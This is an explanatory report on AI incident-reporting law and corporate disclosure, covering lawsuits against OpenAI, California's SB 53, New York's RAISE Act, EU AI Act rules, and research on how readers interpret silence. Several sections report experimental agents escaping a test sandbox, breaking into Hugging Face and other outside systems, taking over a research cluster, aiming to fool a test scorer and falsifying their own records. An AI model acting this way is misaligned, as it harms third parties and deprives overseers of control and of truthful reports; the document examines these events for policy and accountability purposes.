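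American courts often refuse to treat vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, as a factual claim, on the grounds that reasonable people don't rely on it. "Core to our mission" is a likely example, since nobody can measure how central safety is to a company. Florida tries to avoid this problem by arguing that the phrase, along with OpenAI's other marketing, assures people that ChatGPT is safe to use. The overall impression test allows that kind of argument, but a claim about a company's priorities is very different from a claim that its product is safe. California has the same problem with "robust" and "appropriate." Both states would have a better chance with claims that records could disprove, such as "by default" or a promise of continuous monitoring.

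California also faces the problem of applying consumer law to research. Someone who uses ChatGPT to plan a holiday may not care how OpenAI isolates its experimental agents, so the omission may not be material to their choice. Hugging Face was the main victim, but it was harmed because agents broke into its servers, which didn't depend on what OpenAI had told it about safety. The FTC's 2016 restatement also covers only commercial speech, and OpenAI may argue that a technical report is not advertising. A California court applying state law wouldn't have to follow the FTC, but it would face the same question.

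California's best reply is that some customers do care. A business that gives OpenAI's agents access to its files and passwords has good reason to ask whether OpenAI can control them. The state can also rely on its unfairness and nuisance claims, which don't require proof that a customer was misled. It might then win the case without a court deciding whether OpenAI's safety statements were deceptive.

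The claims in both complaints are still allegations. Florida claims personal knowledge of OpenAI's public statements, but makes its other claims "upon information and belief". Much of what it says about deaths comes from other people's lawsuits, and its account of the GPT-4o launch relies heavily on press reports. California makes all its allegations on information and belief, though OpenAI's own reports confirm several of them. If OpenAI asks either court to dismiss the case, the judge will generally assume the alleged facts are true and decide whether they would amount to a violation of the law. If the state won at that stage, it could demand OpenAI's internal records, but the ruling would not establish that OpenAI misled anyone.

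## What incident-reporting laws require AI companies to disclose

Incident-reporting laws require AI companies to tell a government office about certain events, even if they publish nothing. Florida's and California's lawsuits against OpenAI instead concern what it told the public. California's incident-reporting law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act's rules for makers of general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

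### The three laws

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they must report | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four | "Serious incidents", which include a death that a system indirectly led to |
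| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the Code, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Urgent reports go to the police or another suitable authority | The state, which is setting up an office for AI in its Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
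| What the public sees | A yearly summary without company names, from 2027 | A yearly report on AI safety from the new office | Nothing automatically |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

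- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true. This means that a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.
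- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

New York and Illinois use the same definition word for word, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

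New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final, amended version on 27 March 2026. The most obvious difference from California's law is the shorter deadline of 72 hours, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It is less clear when the 72 hours begin. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul counted them from when a company determines that an incident has occurred. According to the sponsor's statement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, companies must report whenever they "reasonably believe" that one has. If the memo's version applies, a company could postpone the deadline by taking longer to decide whether an incident has occurred.

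The EU's definition is much broader. Under Article 3 of the AI Act, a serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories have ten days to report a death and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, starting when they learn that their model was involved.

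The EU's fines can also be larger than California's. California can fine only "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. For a company just over that threshold, a fine of 3% of revenue under the EU's rules would be about $15 million, or 15 times California's maximum for a single violation.

### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 also prohibits developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow the safety framework the law requires them to publish. "Misleading" is broad enough to include some half-truths.

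A company is exempt if its statement was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A company that had never read its own logs might sincerely believe that its tests had gone well, but it would also have to show that it was reasonable to say so without reading them.

A tighter limit is that the ban covers only statements about catastrophic risk. OpenAI's April post was about individual violent users, a subject well outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk, so leaving out Tumbler Ridge almost certainly did not break SB 53. The consumer law behind the Florida and California lawsuits is not limited to catastrophic risk.

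SB 53 lets companies redact the documents it requires them to publish when this is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. Companies must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. Readers can therefore see that something was removed, but they can't tell from the document if the company never wrote about an incident.

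New York's attorney general can sue large developers for making false statements as well as for failing to file reports. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the final act as closely following California's in many respects.

### Would a company have to report a suicide?

Adam Raine died before these duties applied. If a similar death happened today, SB 53 would probably not require a report. One death is far below the threshold of 50, and talking to a suicidal teenager is not one of the three things on the law's list. The only category that might fit is loss of control, which requires just one death or injury. SB 53 doesn't define the phrase, but it more naturally describes a model that its developer cannot restrain, and a company can end a conversation at any time. A family could still argue that a chatbot that ignores its safety training is out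 of control. New York's law would probably not require a report either.

In the EU, a company might have to report a death within ten days, because the definition of a serious incident includes deaths to which an AI system "indirectly" led. But the company makes the first judgement about cause. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death, and a company that took the same view of a new case could decide it had nothing to report. It could also argue that the AI Act, which regulates models on the European market, doesn't cover a death in California.

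### Would it have to report a shooting by a banned user?

The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people and wounded about 25, fewer than 50 in total. Even a higher toll would not have made the shooting reportable under SB 53, because advising someone with a gun is not on the law's list either. The 24-hour rule would not have required a warning, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, and an alarming conversation does not count as one.

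Under European law, whether a company must report an incident depends on what the chatbot did. If ChatGPT helped the shooter improve her ammunition, as *Mother Jones* reported, there is a case that it indirectly led to deaths. That case is very weak if the company knows only that the killer once had an account. Either way, the duty to report begins after someone has been hurt. These definitions would not have required OpenAI to call the police in June 2025.

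Canada's federal privacy law allows a company to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but does not require it to. David Eby wanted to close that gap with a national standard on reporting threats. Unlike the three laws above, such a standard would require companies to warn the police before an attack. Its effect would depend on the threshold for reporting. If the law had used OpenAI's old test of a "credible and imminent" risk, a company could have reviewed the June 2025 account, made the same decision as OpenAI and still complied. The public would also need published totals to see how often companies made such reports.

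### Did OpenAI have to report the attack on Hugging Face?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office added that the law was never meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company".

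Arnold and Llerena reached a more cautious version of the same answer in July. Nobody had died or been injured, which ruled out everything except deception. That category has several parts, and the attack had to satisfy them all:

| What the law requires | How the attack compares |
|---|---|
| The model used deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Uncertain in July, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did |
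| This happened outside a test designed to elicit it | Arguably yes. The test was meant to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company |
| It showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | The hardest part to satisfy, because the damage was limited and remote from mass casualties |

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* is firmer about the exclusion for tests, reporting that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is better, because the exclusion covers tests designed to elicit deception against the developer, whereas OpenAI had asked its agents to break into practice targets.

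Snow's answer also came 16 days before the August reports. Those reports strengthened the case for deception because they showed that agents had aimed to fool the test's scorer and that some had falsified their own records. But the investigators saw little sign of agents trying to deceive people, and the attack would still have to meet the requirement of a materially higher catastrophic risk. A lawyer could now reasonably argue that SB 53 required a report, though the argument might fail.

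This uncertainty comes from how the legislature wrote the law. The duty to report applies only after a company knows whether a model was being deceptive, and finding out often requires an in-depth investigation. Arnold and Llerena argue that the purpose of reporting is to produce this kind of information, so a company should not need to have it before the duty applies.

If OpenAI sent the state a report, the public might not know. KQED reported that the company told Bloomberg it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

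### How a company can comply while the public learns nothing

Suppose a model deceives its developer in a way that meets every part of SB 53's definition, and the company reports it to the Office of Emergency Services on the fifteenth day. The official form has fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. By comparison, the federal crash form that Cruise had to fill in required details from before, during and after the crash.

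California's SB 53 exempts companies' incident reports from public records requests. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, may share them with the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From 2027, it must also produce a yearly report that combines incidents and removes anything that would identify a company, so readers might learn how many incidents the state reviewed but not which companies had them.

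The company could then publish a long post about its safeguards and leave the incident out. The post might break the ban on misleading statements, but only the attorney general can sue over that, and the public would have no reason to complain about an incident it had never heard of.

The documents that the law requires large developers to publish do not have to list incidents that have happened. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. Its published safety framework must explain how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. Large developers also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but those are confidential.

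The legislature justified secrecy by saying that details could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That reason is persuasive while a company is still repairing a security flaw, but less so a year later, and it doesn't explain why the state could never publish a company's name and a one-line description. California already requires companies to disclose certain data breaches when hackers break into their systems, as KQED notes, but it has no equivalent rule for a company whose own AI does the hacking.

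### The European Commission's questions

It is also unclear whether the July attack falls under the EU's rules, even with their broader definition. In October the AI Office formally requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). She did not name the companies in public. The questions covered external evaluation, how companies monitor their models' use, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

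The companies' best defence may be that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company had put an agent into service if the agent escaped during development.

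Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes an unnamed Commission official who told Euronews that the Commission would not police testing, but that the AI Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The attack on Hugging Face affected customers in the EU.

Scannell's reading fits the exemption's wording better, and he said the law's drafters had never envisaged agents escaping during tests. But the exemption would make little sense if a company could avoid responsibility for harm to outsiders by calling the cause research. It may also not protect every model equally, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol by the time it admitted to the attack. The exact dates could therefore matter for that model, though they don't for the unreleased one. The attack also ended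 about three weeks before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, which gives OpenAI another possible argument.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials wanted more information about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which would be a different violation from failing to report them. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

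These inquiries began with incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had already made public, so the inquiries cannot show whether the AI Office would have learned of the attacks if the companies had stayed quiet. The Commission's scientific advisers warned at a meeting in October that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny.

### Proposals to widen the duty

On 3 August, Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that on 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The company supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it.

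OpenAI proposed narrowly defining the incidents that developers should watch for as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face would clearly qualify. The edits that agents made to a teacher's chemistry wiki probably would not, if anyone could edit the site. The takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster would not qualify either, because OpenAI is not a third party. OpenAI separately asked for stronger rules on internal security.

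On 18 November, California Governor Gavin Newsom's administration recommended wider incident reporting, independent safety tests and a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency (Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026)). In early December, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1, which would require companies to report loss-of-control incidents and lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). The legislature can take up the bill in January.

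The bill would remove most of the doubt about attacks like the one in July. The lower threshold may help families like the Raines less than it appears to. If the rest of the definition stays as it is, a suicide or a shooting would still not count unless the model had helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime by itself or escaped control. Companies would send the state more reports, but the public could not read them unless lawmakers also changed the exemption from public records requests.

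## Why companies leave incidents out, and what silence tells a reader

Most of the information companies report under the reporting laws goes to officials, so the public still depends on what AI companies choose to publish. Companies have several reasons for leaving incidents out, some of them good. But a good reason for withholding details may not justify leaving out the event itself. A reader can test this by asking whether the reason would also rule out one plain sentence, such as "Our agents broke into another company's systems in July, and we are still investigating."

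### Seven reasons for silence

| Reason | What a company can fairly leave out | Does it justify not acknowledging the event? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal advice during a lawsuit | Opinions about fault and its version of disputed facts | No, if the lawsuit is public |
| Privacy of users and victims | Names, conversations and medical details | Only if the sentence would identify someone whose story is not public. A combined count may solve this |
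| A police investigation | Evidence, and anything that could alert a suspect | For a time, if the police ask |
| Security | How an attack worked, and which flaws are still open | Until the company fixes the flaw, if the bare fact would help attackers find it |
| Unproven causation | Any claim that the product caused the harm | No, unless the only known link is that someone involved had an account |
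| Fear of looking worse than silent rivals | Nothing | No |
| Protecting the company's reputation | Nothing | No |

Lawyers and communications staff often disagree about how much to publish. *How to tell the crisis*, a study of companies that reveal their own violations, describes this tension as well established. The standard advice in crisis management is to disclose quickly and fully, but organisations hesitate because they fear the legal and social consequences of what a spokesperson says.

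Lawyers have a reason to leave incidents out of safety statements, since a company's disclosures can be used against it. When California sued OpenAI, some of the facts that were hardest to deny came from OpenAI's own reports on the Hugging Face attack. But leaving incidents out is legally risky too. All three of Cruise's fines were for incomplete accounts of its crash. Deleting an incident from a post about safeguards may help the company in one lawsuit and expose it to another, because under consumer law, a post is judged by the overall impression it gives.

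A police investigation can justify complete silence while a suspect is at large, but it can't explain why OpenAI left Tumbler Ridge out of its April post. The shooter was dead, and the company had publicly confirmed in February that it had banned the shooter's account.

If a company mentions a crime on its safety page, many readers will suspect that its chatbot played a part, even if the company says it doesn't know, because they expect the page to mention only relevant events. The company can therefore reasonably leave out crimes whose only connection to its product is that the suspect had an account. It has a much weaker excuse if its own staff had flagged the suspect's conversations.

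Companies have reason to fear looking worse than silent rivals, because readers who simply count published incidents will think the most candid companies are the least safe. This is a good argument for requiring every company to report, but it doesn't excuse a misleading statement in the meantime. How much a company's candor hurts it depends on how readers interpret its rivals' silence.

### Why silence should look like bad news

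Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes that each hold between zero and 100 apples. Buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. He can be as vague as he likes about the number, but he can't lie.

If a seller says a box holds "at least six" apples, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. He gains nothing by being vague, so he states the exact number.

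Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches a similar result for a salesman who can hide facts about his product but can't misreport them. The buyer's best strategy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that the salesman withholds information only if it is very unfavourable. The salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

Economists call this chain of reasoning unravelling. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0 and who can choose whether to reveal them:

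1. Suppose only students with at least 3.8 reveal their grades. The silent students then average 2.9, so people assume that anyone silent has about 2.9.
2. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 now look worse than they are, so they reveal their grades too. The average of those who are still silent falls to 2.45.
3. Students above 2.45 now have the same reason to speak up. This continues until only those at the very bottom have nothing to gain.

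If AI companies behaved like these students, those with the cleanest records would publish them first, the next cleanest would follow, and soon only those with the worst records would be silent. Readers wouldn't need a law requiring companies to report incidents, and a company that disclosed its incidents wouldn't be at a disadvantage to a rival that stayed silent.

The argument depends on assumptions that mostly don't hold for AI incidents. Grossman considered claims that anyone can easily check after the sale, such as a diamond's weight, but outsiders can't easily check how many times a company's agents have escaped. He also assumed that disclosure costs nothing.

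Even a modest drawback to disclosure stops the unravelling. In Smith's example, suppose that revealing a grade is as bad for a student as losing 0.3 grade points. Every student below 2.6 would then stay silent. Those students average 2.3, and a student with exactly 2.6 would gain nothing by revealing it, because subtracting 0.3 also leaves 2.3. For an AI company, the drawback might be a lawsuit, or weeks of engineers' time spent reconstructing what happened.

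### When readers can't tell whether there is anything to report

Milgrom's sceptical buyer must also be able to tell that the salesman is withholding something. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news that would affect their company's share price but not its later earnings. One of his answers, which Smith sets out, is that investors don't know whether the manager has any news.

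Suppose half the students have lost their transcripts and can't prove it. The argument now goes differently:

1. A silent student may simply have lost the transcript, so people can't assume the worst. Students without transcripts average 3.0, like the class as a whole.
2. A student with a 2.2 can now stay silent and pass for one of them.
3. People know that some students will do this, so they lower their estimate for everyone who is silent. They can't lower it all the way to 2.0, because most of the silent students really have lost their transcripts.
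4. The process settles at about 2.83. Students above that reveal their grades, students below it stay silent, and people assume that a silent student has about 2.83.

Smith's equations give a cut-off of about 2.48 if only one student in ten has lost a transcript. Bad students can therefore hide more easily when more of their classmates have no transcript to show.

The argument assumes that students who reveal their grades tell the truth, that people know how common lost transcripts are, and that students care only about how people judge them now. Smith thinks Dye's model suits drug trials, whose results arrive at times investors can't predict. He is less sure that it suits earnings forecasts, since a company almost always knows something about its earnings.

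AI incidents are more like the drug trials. A company that publishes nothing may have had no incident, missed one, or withheld one it knew about, and outsiders can't tell which. Anthropic's models broke into an outside system in January 2026, but the company didn't find the evidence in its own records until August. A company also benefits if people believe it has nothing to report, which gives it less reason to search its own logs.

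Outside news can sometimes show that a silent company was withholding information. In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, Jung and Kwon (1988) consider what happens when investors learn bad news from another source. If managers then release information showing that things are less bad than investors feared, the managers probably had it all along. OpenAI did something similar in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits when it responded to the plaintiffs' quotes from the shooter's chats with a count of ChatGPT's refusals. The count proves that OpenAI had analysed the chats by the time it replied, but not that it had done so by April.

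### How much silence should reassure a reader

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company has a serious known incident with probability 0.4, and if it has one, it discloses it with probability *d*. A company with no incident has nothing to disclose and stays silent. After hearing nothing, a reader should put the probability of a serious known incident at:

0.4 × (1 − *d*) ÷ [0.4 × (1 − *d*) + 0.6]

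The top line is the chance that a company has an incident and hides it, and the bottom line is the chance that a company is silent for either reason. It may be easier to picture 100 companies, 40 of which have an incident:

| Chance of disclosing an incident (*d*) | Companies that disclose | Silent with an incident | Silent without one | Chance that a silent company has an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
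| 0.1 | 4 | 36 | 60 | 36 in 96, or about 38% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 20 in 80, or 25% |
| 0.9 | 36 | 4 | 60 | 4 in 64, or about 6% |

A company's silence about incidents is reassuring only if companies usually disclose them. For example, a reader might start out thinking there is a 40% chance that a company has had an incident, then find that its safety statement mentions none. If companies disclose one incident in ten, the chance falls only to about 38%, but if they disclose nine in ten, it falls to about 6%.

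Readers can't easily estimate *d* because they see only the incidents that companies disclosed or outsiders discovered. According to news reports of California's lawsuit, OpenAI had published 27 of at least 80 incidents. If both numbers count the same thing, which is doubtful, *d* is about a third, and silence would lower the reader's estimate from 40% to only 31%. Companies may also be more willing to publish minor incidents than embarrassing ones, so a good record of disclosing minor incidents can make *d* look higher than it is for those that matter most.

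The reader's initial estimate of how likely an incident is also matters. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each found that agents had attacked outsiders during hacking tests. A reader might therefore think it 90% likely that another company running many such tests has a similar incident on record. If that company would disclose such an incident half the time, its silence lowers the estimate only to about 82%.

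Silence is stronger evidence of an incident when it follows a direct question, because a company with nothing to hide can easily answer. Suppose a reporter asks each of the 100 companies in the earlier example, half of which would disclose an incident, whether it has had one. If 48 of the 60 companies without an incident say no, the silent companies are the other 12 and the 20 that are hiding an incident. A silent company then has a 63% chance of having had an incident, compared with 40% for the whole group. Cruise did not respond when *Forbes* asked whether its car had dragged the pedestrian. A refusal to comment still isn't an admission, and it carries little information if the company refuses every such question.

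### Experiments on how people read silence

These calculations assume a careful reader, and most people are less careful. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had volunteers play a simple game in which a sender had private information and could reveal it or say nothing. A receiver then had to act without knowing what the sender had kept back.

In a disclosure experiment, senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to respond, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback. Readers of safety statements rarely get such feedback, because they seldom find out what a company left out.

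An AI company usually says something, though, so it has to choose which of many true facts to include. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, studied this kind of choice with 414 students at Columbia University and New York University. A computer chose a red or yellow urn with equal probability. In the red urn, 45% of the balls were marked A, 10% were marked D, and the rest were marked B or C. The yellow urn had the shares of A and D reversed.

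The sender saw the urn's colour and some balls drawn from it, and could show a few of them to the receiver. The receiver then estimated the chance that the urn was red. Senders earned more when this estimate was higher, whatever the true colour, and receivers earned more by being accurate. Senders couldn't fake a ball, so they could mislead only by choosing which balls to show.

When the sender had drawn only one ball and chose to show an A, receivers put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average. This is the correct answer if senders always show an A, since 45 is 82% of 45 plus 10. When the sender had drawn 50 balls and could show one, an A was very weak evidence for the red urn, because more than 99% of such draws from the yellow urn contain at least one. If every sender showed their best ball, the correct estimate would be about 50%, but receivers said 64%.

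Some senders didn't show their best ball, so an A was slightly better evidence than it would have been if they all had. Farina and colleagues calculated that, given how senders actually behaved, receivers should have lowered their estimates by about 26 points when the number of balls rose from one to 50. Receivers knew they were seeing selected evidence, but they lowered their estimates by only 17 points.

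Receivers made errors of similar size whether senders hid bad balls or picked out good ones. Picking out good ones caused more error overall because it was far more common. Requiring senders to show a fixed number of balls would hardly have helped receivers who were shown hand-picked ones, because senders with many balls to choose from already showed about as many as they could.

OpenAI's April post resembles the game with 50 balls. The company knew a great deal about how it handles violent users, and it published a selection of favourable facts. Readers of the post were worse off than the students, who knew how many balls the sender had drawn.

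A minority of senders refused to mislead anyone. When the urn was yellow, they often showed their worst balls. In one version of the game, these senders made up 9% of all senders and earned an average of 32 points, compared with 60 for those who showed their best balls. They earned less partly because players got a new random partner in every round, so nobody could build a reputation for honesty, whereas an AI company can because it publishes under its own name.

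Other experiments point the same way:

- **Telling people one thing doesn't make them suspicious about another.** In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders expected that if they revealed only one attribute, receivers would become more sceptical about the one they kept back. Receivers didn't.
- **People make generous assumptions about missing facts.** Across six experiments described in *Mind The (Information) Gap*, consumers failed to distinguish deliberate omissions from accidental ones. When they did notice that a marketer had withheld something on purpose, they still judged the omission charitably.
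- **Good news from elsewhere can make silence look better.** Chen and Jin (2026), in *When Public Signals Backfire*, gave receivers a public clue about what the sender knew. The more favourable the clue, the less senders disclosed and the better receivers thought of silence. Receivers could end up knowing less than they would have without the clue, especially when it was only moderately reliable.

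The last result suggests that readers should be wary of relying on a company's good reputation to fill gaps in its statement. A reputation for caution provides some information, but it can't replace an account of what happened.

Students guessing the colour of an urn for about $30 are in a different situation from parents reading about a chatbot their child uses. Some readers of safety statements are also specialists with time to compare documents. Futurism's reporter noticed within a day what OpenAI's April post had left out, and less sceptical readers could then learn about it from her article.

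### Whether it pays to reveal bad news first

Researchers in crisis communication call it "stealing thunder" when an organisation announces its own bad news before the media do. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that this was effective when participants weren't explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. People who read an AI company's post about its own safety may be well aware that it is meant to persuade them, so stealing thunder could be less effective with them.

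Timing also affects how people respond to regret. *Implications of Stealing Thunder* (2013) found that when an organisation disclosed its own crisis, expressing sadness left it with a better reputation than giving a purely rational account. When the organisation responded only after the news was out, expressing sadness made no difference. Altman's apology to Tumbler Ridge came two months after the *Wall Street Journal*'s report, so on this evidence it may have done little for OpenAI's reputation, however sincere it was.

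The effect may also depend on culture. In *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, Zhou and Shin compared six pairs of real crises in Western and non-Western countries and concluded that the strategy may not be equally powerful everywhere. With so few cases, other differences between the crises could explain the results.

A greater limitation is that these studies leave out the possibility that nobody will ever find out, which a company has to consider when deciding whether to disclose an incident. *Should the shady steal thunder?*, for example, gave 273 Dutch participants scenarios in which an organisation either did or did not break its own bad news, but the public learned of the crisis in both cases.

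A company can protect its reputation better by staying silent about an incident it expects to stay hidden, even if announcing the incident would do less damage than having it exposed. Suppose an incident would do 10 units of damage to a company's reputation if a journalist revealed it, but only 6 if the company announced it first. If the chance of discovery is 30%, silence does 3 units of damage on average, half as much as disclosure. Silence remains less damaging on average as long as the chance of discovery is below 60%.

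By this reasoning, Cruise should have disclosed the dragging at once because outsiders were likely to find out, while a company whose chatbot gives dangerous advice in private has much less to fear from staying silent. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet about some of its models' break-ins too, but it told the affected organisations and published an account.

Anthropic may have felt that it owed this to the victims. It may also have wanted a reputation for being forthcoming. Smith points out that managers reveal bad news more often than the standard models predict, and suggests that some do so for this reason. Such a reputation would also make the company's silence more reassuring when it next had nothing to report, because readers could assume a higher *d*.

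## How to judge whether a safety statement is complete

A company's reputation for candour helps readers decide how far to trust that its safety statement is complete, but they can often check for omissions directly. Court filings, news reports and incident databases contain much of what a company may have left out. Checking a statement against these sources takes three steps: deciding what the statement covers, listing what outsiders know about that subject, and asking ten questions about the differences between the list and the statement.

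### Decide what the statement covers

A reader should first write down which product, period and kind of harm the statement covers, and who its audience is. For OpenAI's post of 28 April 2026, the note might read: "ChatGPT; no period given; violence against other people, with a paragraph on self-harm; anyone who visits the website." When a company gives no period, readers can fairly judge the statement against everything the company knew on the day it published.

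This can turn up omissions that are easy to miss. In that one paragraph on self-harm, OpenAI described how ChatGPT guides people in distress towards real-world support. The lawsuits over users' suicides were therefore also relevant, but the post didn't mention that a judge had coordinated 13 such cases three months earlier. Leaving this out matters less than leaving out Tumbler Ridge, because most of the post is about violence.

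The note also protects the company from unfair complaints. A post about parental controls doesn't have to mention an attack by experimental agents.

A company can define the scope of a statement so that it narrowly excludes bad news. Anthropic's September claim that Claude had never tried to conceal its actions was accurate only because the post excluded the UK test, though Anthropic did tell readers about the exclusion. After noting what a statement covers, readers can then check whether it narrowly excludes a serious incident.

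### List what outsiders know

For each incident, the list needs to include what happened, when the company learned of it, and how firm the evidence is (alleged, admitted, or found by a court or regulator). It also needs to draw on more than one source.

| Source | How incidents get into it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Court filings | Someone sues and sets out their version. Later filings may quote internal records | People who never sue, and evidence that stays sealed or never emerges because the case settles |
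| Regulators | Companies file the reports that the law requires, or officials investigate | Events below the legal threshold, and reports that stay confidential |
| News | Reporters follow up tips, leaks and documents | Private conversations, minor harms and places where few reporters cover AI |
| AI Incident Database | People submit published reports, and editors group them by event | Anything nobody has published |
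| The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Software collects and classifies articles from news outlets around the world | Anything the news did not cover |
| The company's other documents | The company writes to ministers, courts or specialists | Whatever it leaves out everywhere |

The two databases describe the Tumbler Ridge shooting differently. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1375* is about OpenAI, which "allegedly did not alert" the police. It collects 45 reports, including O'Leary's letter and Altman's apology, which it labels as responses. An editor's note explains that the event qualifies because of how OpenAI flagged and escalated the conversations. But the entry is listed under the date of the shooting, so a search for failures in 2025 would miss OpenAI's decision that June. The summary also omits the second account and the employees who wanted to call the police, so readers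 have to open the reports to learn about them.

The title of the OECD's entry *ChatGPT Misuse Linked to Canadian School Shooting* focuses on the user's conduct. An AI system wrote the summary and the reasons for listing the event. The reasons describe the use of ChatGPT first as "directly linked" to the deaths, then as having "indirectly led" to them. The summary's death toll of nine includes the shooter. An entry like this is useful for discovering that something happened, but it is poor evidence of what caused it.

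Reports written by people contain errors too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's report card on nine AI companies, dates the Florida State University shooting to 2026 instead of 2025. It also states that 12 OpenAI employees recommended calling the police about the Tumbler Ridge user, whereas the *Wall Street Journal* reported that about a dozen discussed it and some were in favour. Any fact that affects the final judgement should come from the original document.

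Many labels in these databases now come from software. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested how well AI models sort incidents into categories. At first they did almost as well as people at identifying the type of risk but much worse at assigning the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. After the researchers improved the instructions, one model's labels agreed with people's labels at least as well as people's labels agreed with one another, though only on a small pilot sample. A reader who filters a database by severity should check some of the entries the filter removes.

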